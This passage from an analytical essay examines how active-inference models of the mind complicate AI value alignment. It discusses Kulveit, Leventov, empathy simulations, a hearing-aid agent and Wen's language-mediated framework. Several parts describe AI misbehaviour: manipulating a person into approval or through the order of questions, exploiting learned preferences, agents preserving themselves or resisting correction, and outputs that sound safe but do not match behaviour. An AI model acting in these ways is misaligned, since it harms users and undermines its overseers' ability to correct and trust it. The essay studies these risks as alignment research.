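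Kulveit also suspects that a person's values may have no definite meaning outside the range of their models. Suppose a woman's preferred distribution gives "my mother is alive" a probability of 0.99 and "my mother is dead" 0.01. After her mother dies, a company offers a program that talks just as her mother did. The surprise is 0.01 if the woman counts this as her mother being alive and 4.61 if she counts it as her mother being dead. Her preferences don't determine which category applies, and a machine that picked one would be supplying a value she may not have.

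Another difficulty is that the subsystems may disagree. Kulveit thinks a utility function describes each subsystem better than it describes the whole person. Suppose, for example, that three subsystems decide by majority vote how a man spends his evenings.

| Subsystem | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Restaurant | Party | Home |
| Status | Party | Home | Restaurant |
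| Rest | Home | Restaurant | Party |

The man will choose the restaurant over the party, the party over staying home, and staying home over the restaurant. No reward function or preferred distribution over the three evenings can produce these choices, because each would have to rank some evening above itself.

A machine that asks him two questions can also control where he ends up by choosing which two options to offer first, even if he answers honestly every time. If it first offers the restaurant or the party, and then offers his choice or staying home, he stays home. If it starts with the party and home, he ends up at the restaurant, and if it starts with home and the restaurant, he ends up at the party.

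Kulveit distinguishes four things that "alignment" with such a person could mean, and has a concern about each.

| What the machine aligns with | What it might do for the man | Kulveit's concern |
|---|---|---|
| What his mind produces as an answer, without asking him | Choose the evening it predicts he will approve | A very capable machine could manipulate him into approving |
| The same, but with questions, as in an assistance game | Ask him to choose between evenings | Its questions can give some subsystems more influence than others |
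| His whole mind, including the way it settles conflicts | Learn from a large record of human data how he would decide | The balance between subsystems may shift as the machine's model of them grows more powerful |
| What he wants the machine to do | Work out what sort of help he wants | There may be no single stable answer |

The first two can merge in practice, because a machine that never asks questions can still act in ways meant to draw a reaction. Kulveit also expects that much of what a person wants is to fit in with others, so a machine might learn more from a group than from each member separately. More hopefully, the subsystems should agree on some things, such as not dying horribly. When they all rank the same outcome last, the order of the questions no longer matters.

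A critic in the comments agrees that inferring values is hard but denies that predictive processing reveals new reasons for this. The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation already shows that preferences alone can't separate beliefs from values in a standard theory of expected utility. Since active inference can reproduce that theory's choices, the critic considers the choice between them a matter of theoretical taste. The critic would also welcome a mind made of several agents, each with its own utility function, because a machine could serve them all if it could divide the benefits fairly.

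Kulveit replies that the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation is much more limited and leaves the structure of a person's decisions intact. Among the parts of his own view, he gives predictive processing as a theory of perception a probability of 0.95, active inference as a basic design of the mind 0.6, and Friston's account of where goals come from only 0.1 as a complete explanation.

I think the critic is mostly right. The voting example works for any mind with three conflicting motives, whether they are predictions, utilities or something else. A reward function also has no entry for a program that talks like someone's mother. But the critic's fair division assumes that the machine can tell the subsystems apart and compare their gains, and it can't do either from the man's choices alone.

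### Sharing beliefs instead of goals

If beliefs and goals are so hard to separate, perhaps a machine should share people's beliefs and let the goals follow. Leventov (2023), in *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*, makes this proposal. In active inference, he argues, a goal is only a predicted state in a plan, and the agent can abandon it at any step. So people and machines should align their generative models, which he divides into three parts:

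- methodology, which covers how to reason, including how to reason about ethics;
- science, meaning the laws by which the world changes;
- facts about the state of the world.

Leventov expects people and machines that share the same methods, science and facts to arrive at the same predictions and plans. Without these, pursuing a shared goal is likely to go wrong. For example, a machine told to make people happy would need an account of what happiness is, how to recognize it, and whether the machine may make other living beings unhappy in the process.

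Leventov is right that agreement on the words of a goal isn't enough, but neither is agreement on beliefs. A commenter, winstonne, imagines cloning an agent and putting both copies in a place with resources for only one, where they must compete even though their models are identical. Leventov accepted this as a valid caveat and said his post should have taken more account of game theory.

The problem also arises without clones. Suppose Anna and Ben have the same illness and there is only one dose of medicine. Whoever takes it will recover, and the other will die. Both know this, and each has a preferred distribution that gives "I recover" a probability of 0.99.

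| | Anna's goal term | Ben's goal term |
|---|---|---|
| Anna takes the dose | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Ben takes the dose | 4.61 | 0.01 |

More evidence can't reconcile them, because they already agree about everything that will happen. Their preferences even have the same wording, but "I" refers to a different person in each.

Leventov could answer that his methodology includes ethics, and that the patients could use a shared ethics to decide who should get the dose. They might agree to draw lots or to treat the younger patient, which would settle the dispute if each cared more about following the rule than about recovering. But then they would share a value, and the proposal would no longer replace aligning goals with aligning beliefs.

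winstonne suggests in other comments that a machine could avoid much of the problem by respecting boundaries around what others control. A traffic system might want to bulldoze a car-free neighborhood to improve the city's traffic flow by 5%. If it respected the residents' property rights, it would have to negotiate with them first, and would not need to infer what they want in order to know that. The idea suits cases in which people already agree on who controls what. Nobody yet has a right to the single dose of medicine, so a machine that had to allocate it would find no boundary to respect.

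### Modeling a partner and caring about the partner

Leventov's proposal leaves open how much one agent will do for another once it understands the other perfectly. Recent simulations address this directly.

Earlier active-inference models of cooperation mostly assumed that agents had the same generative model. Pitliya and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, drop this assumption and let an agent reason about a partner's separate beliefs and goals while it plans. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, credit that work with improving cooperation without explicit communication. They ask whether understanding a partner is enough when the agent could gain by exploiting that partner.

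Their agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. An agent scores an action by

$$G_{\text{social}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}$$

where the two terms are its own and its partner's expected payoffs with the sign reversed. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the agent cares about the partner, from 0 for not at all to 1 for caring about nothing else. A separate part of the agent predicts the partner's next move from the history of the game.

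A single round shows why the two parts do different work. Let $q$ be the predicted probability that the partner cooperates. By cooperating instead of defecting, the agent gives up $1+q$ and the partner gains $4-q$, so cooperating has the better score when

$$\lambda > \frac{1+q}{5}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, the agent always defects, however well it predicts its partner. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, it should cooperate with a partner who is certain to defect and defect against one who is certain to cooperate, because it gains more by exploiting a cooperator. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, it cooperates with everyone.

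The simulated agents played many rounds and chose with some noise, but the results fit this account. Mutual cooperation lasted when both agents had a high enough $\lambda$. When only one did, the other exploited it. Letting agents with a $\lambda$ of 0 learn about their opponents did not increase cooperation much. Learning helped a little when the agents were already close to cooperating. Planning further ahead helped much more if the partner reciprocated, for example by copying the agent's last move.

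The lesson for alignment is that a machine could learn exactly what people want and use that knowledge against them. But in Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, the agents know the payoffs, so they don't have to learn what their partners want. The value of $\lambda$ is also set by hand, and the agents choose actions directly from the payoff table, without using their preferred distributions. The simulations therefore test what happens once a machine cares about someone, but not how it would find out what that person wants, which is the problem in the assistance game.

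If such an agent put separate weights on its own payoff and its partner's, an observer could learn from its choices how it divides its concern between the two players, but not how much it cares about either. This is because doubling both weights has exactly the same effect as doubling choice precision, as Albarracin and colleagues confirmed by simulation.

### A hearing aid that learns from complaints

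Podusenko and colleagues (2022), in *AIDA*, built an active-inference agent that does have to learn what its user wants, in order to adjust a hearing aid. A device with ten controls and five useful values for each has almost ten million possible settings, and people prefer different settings in a restaurant and on a walk. When the sound is wrong, the wearer taps a watch or makes a small gesture, and the agent immediately tries another setting.

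The agent keeps its own goal separate from the wearer's preferences. Its preferred distribution favors one observation, a positive rating from the wearer. It learns what the wearer likes using a statistical model in which similar settings tend to get similar ratings. It picks each new setting by expected free energy, so it looks for settings that it expects the wearer to like or that would teach it something about the wearer's taste. This resembles an assistance game, except that the agent pursues the rating rather than the reward behind it. Because it controls only two volumes, one for speech and one for noise, it has little opportunity to win approval except by improving the sound, but it would have more if it could also talk to the wearer.

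Podusenko and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated wearer who had one ideal setting and was less likely to approve settings farther from it. In 66 of 80 runs, the agent found a setting the wearer approved within the 80 attempts allowed. The first approval in those runs came after a median of 29.5 attempts. That is many settings for a person to reject during one dinner, and the simulation had only two controls. The experiment also didn't compare the agent with one that tried settings at random, so it doesn't show how much the search by expected free energy helped.

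Podusenko and colleagues also built a web demonstration in which visitors can listen and give ratings. They did not test the agent on hearing-aid wearers, which they say would need a randomized controlled trial. The part that separates speech from noise was still too slow for such a trial.

The simulated wearer rated every attempt, but Podusenko and colleagues expect real wearers to stay silent when they are satisfied, and the agent treats silence as missing data. Suppose a setting satisfies someone 80% of the time, and they report half of the bad moments but only 5% of the good ones. About 71% of their ratings will be negative, so the agent will conclude that a good setting usually fails. To avoid this, it would need a model of when people give ratings.

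*A Probabilistic Generative Model for Spectral Speech Enhancement* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of device, points out that only a wearer's appraisals are available, not their true preferences. It therefore uses a Bayesian model to carry uncertainty about those preferences through to the sound the device produces.

*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes a harder version of the problem in a thought experiment about a music speaker. The speaker has incomplete information about its user's taste, which changes when the user is tired or working and may prefer silence. Someone choosing music for a party may pick songs they would never play alone. The user is also trying to make the speaker respond predictably, so a gesture may reflect what they think the speaker will understand as well as what they want to hear.

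### Preferences written in words

The hearing-aid agent needs only one simple preference of its own. A general-purpose machine would need far more, and a long list of numbers in C would be hard to check. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes writing A, B, C and D as sentences for a large language model to interpret. C might contain an instruction to keep solutions simple while passing every test. The machine would consist of many agents in layers, with human values at the outermost layer and each layer passing preferences down to the next.

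Wen calls the work conceptual and has not run the experiments he proposes. They would test it on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. They would also measure whether the agents respond to correction partway through a task, whether their preferences drift, and how easily people can follow their reasoning.

Keeping C in separate, readable sentences would make some mistakes easier to spot, and it keeps wanting distinct from expecting. But sentences don't specify the scale of the preferences. An instruction to keep the user comfortable could correspond to a preferred probability of 0.8 or 0.99, and that difference can decide whether an agent takes a gamble or a guaranteed good outcome. Wen has the agents compare plans using both forms of expected free energy and reconsider if the results differ. This could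 catch errors in reasoning but not a badly chosen preference, because both forms use the same C.

Wen also claims that the drive to minimize surprise makes a machine more willing to accept correction. But the mountain car cancelled unexpected pushes, and a machine with a firmly held goal might treat a human correction the same way. It would accept correction only if its preferences gave it a reason to. Wen himself expects some agents to develop ways to preserve themselves, and recommends watching what obsolete ones do when they are about to be replaced.

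Wen's safeguards against this are that agents must state their intermediate goals in plain language, and that each agent starts with safety constraints it can't change. The design weakens the second safeguard by letting a high-level agent create new agents with different preferences when the system gets stuck. The first works only if the sentences describe what the language model actually does. Wen warns that a rival approach, which trains models on written principles, may teach them to produce safe-sounding text that has no connection to their behavior. His own agents would face the same risk, because they would need a language model to turn the sentences in C into actions.
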